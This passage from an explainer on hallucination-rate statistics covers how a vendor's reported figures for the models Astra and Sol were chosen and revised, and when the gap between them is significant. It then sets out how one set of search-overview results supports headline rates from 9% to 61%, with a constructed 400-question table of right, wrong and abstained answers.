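4. **Which model and settings produced the figure?** In a footnote, OpenAI describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". Where lower is better, that presumably means the lowest rate at any reasoning level. Choosing the lowest of several noisy results makes a model look slightly better than it is. OpenAI also warns that the system prompts and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT.
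5. **Who or what labelled the answers, and how accurately?** Neither the classifier nor its error rates are public.
6. **Is the difference larger than chance would produce?** That depends on the missing item count. If each prompt produced one response, Astra's 8-point lead over Sol would be statistically significant with about 90 prompts. The change from 4.2% to 2% would need about 475, if the two runs were separate samples.
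7. **Has the figure changed, and did the publisher explain why?** It changed twice, with only a general explanation.

Astra probably hallucinates less than Sol on this test, since even a small test could detect an 8-point gap and the gap remained after the revision. Whether Astra's rate is nearer 2% or 4% is much less certain. The figure gives almost no information about how often a ChatGPT user will see a false statement, although The Next Web (2026) reported it simply as a fall in Astra's hallucination rate.

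### One number or a table of rates

A single rate works well when the test stays the same and someone has to make a decision. A developer who runs the same 400 questions on every new version can refuse to release any version whose rate rises by more than a set amount. Choosing one main figure in advance also makes it harder to pick the most flattering result from a table afterward.

Outside that setting, a single figure is easy to misread. In *Astra*, its article on the launch, the Brazilian magazine Veja expects readers to think Artificial Analysis' 51% means that the model gets 51% of its answers wrong. Veja responds that the test is deliberately hard. The denominator matters more, because the 51% is a share of only the responses that were not correct.

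Oumi's 1,609 overviews show how many different headlines one set of results can support.

| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Overviews with a wrong answer | 9% |
| Claims that the linked passages don't support | 33% |
| Overviews with a right answer and an unsupported claim | 52% |
| Right answers with an unsupported claim | 57% |
| Overviews that are wrong or not fully supported | 61% |

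Google could accurately quote the first row, and a critic the last. Webb calls 50% of overviews untrustworthy in the headline, but the post's definition requires a trustworthy overview to be both correct and fully supported, which makes the figure 61%.

A small table can prevent most of these misunderstandings. For the constructed example, three rows are enough to show how the answers changed with search.

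| Share of all 400 questions | Baseline run | Tool-augmented run |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| Wrong | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Abstained | 15.0% | 7.5% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so a lower share of wrong answers means a higher share in at least one other row. Readers can work out selective risk and the rate among non-correct responses from the same six numbers. The table doesn't separate hedged answers from plain ones, which would take two more rows.
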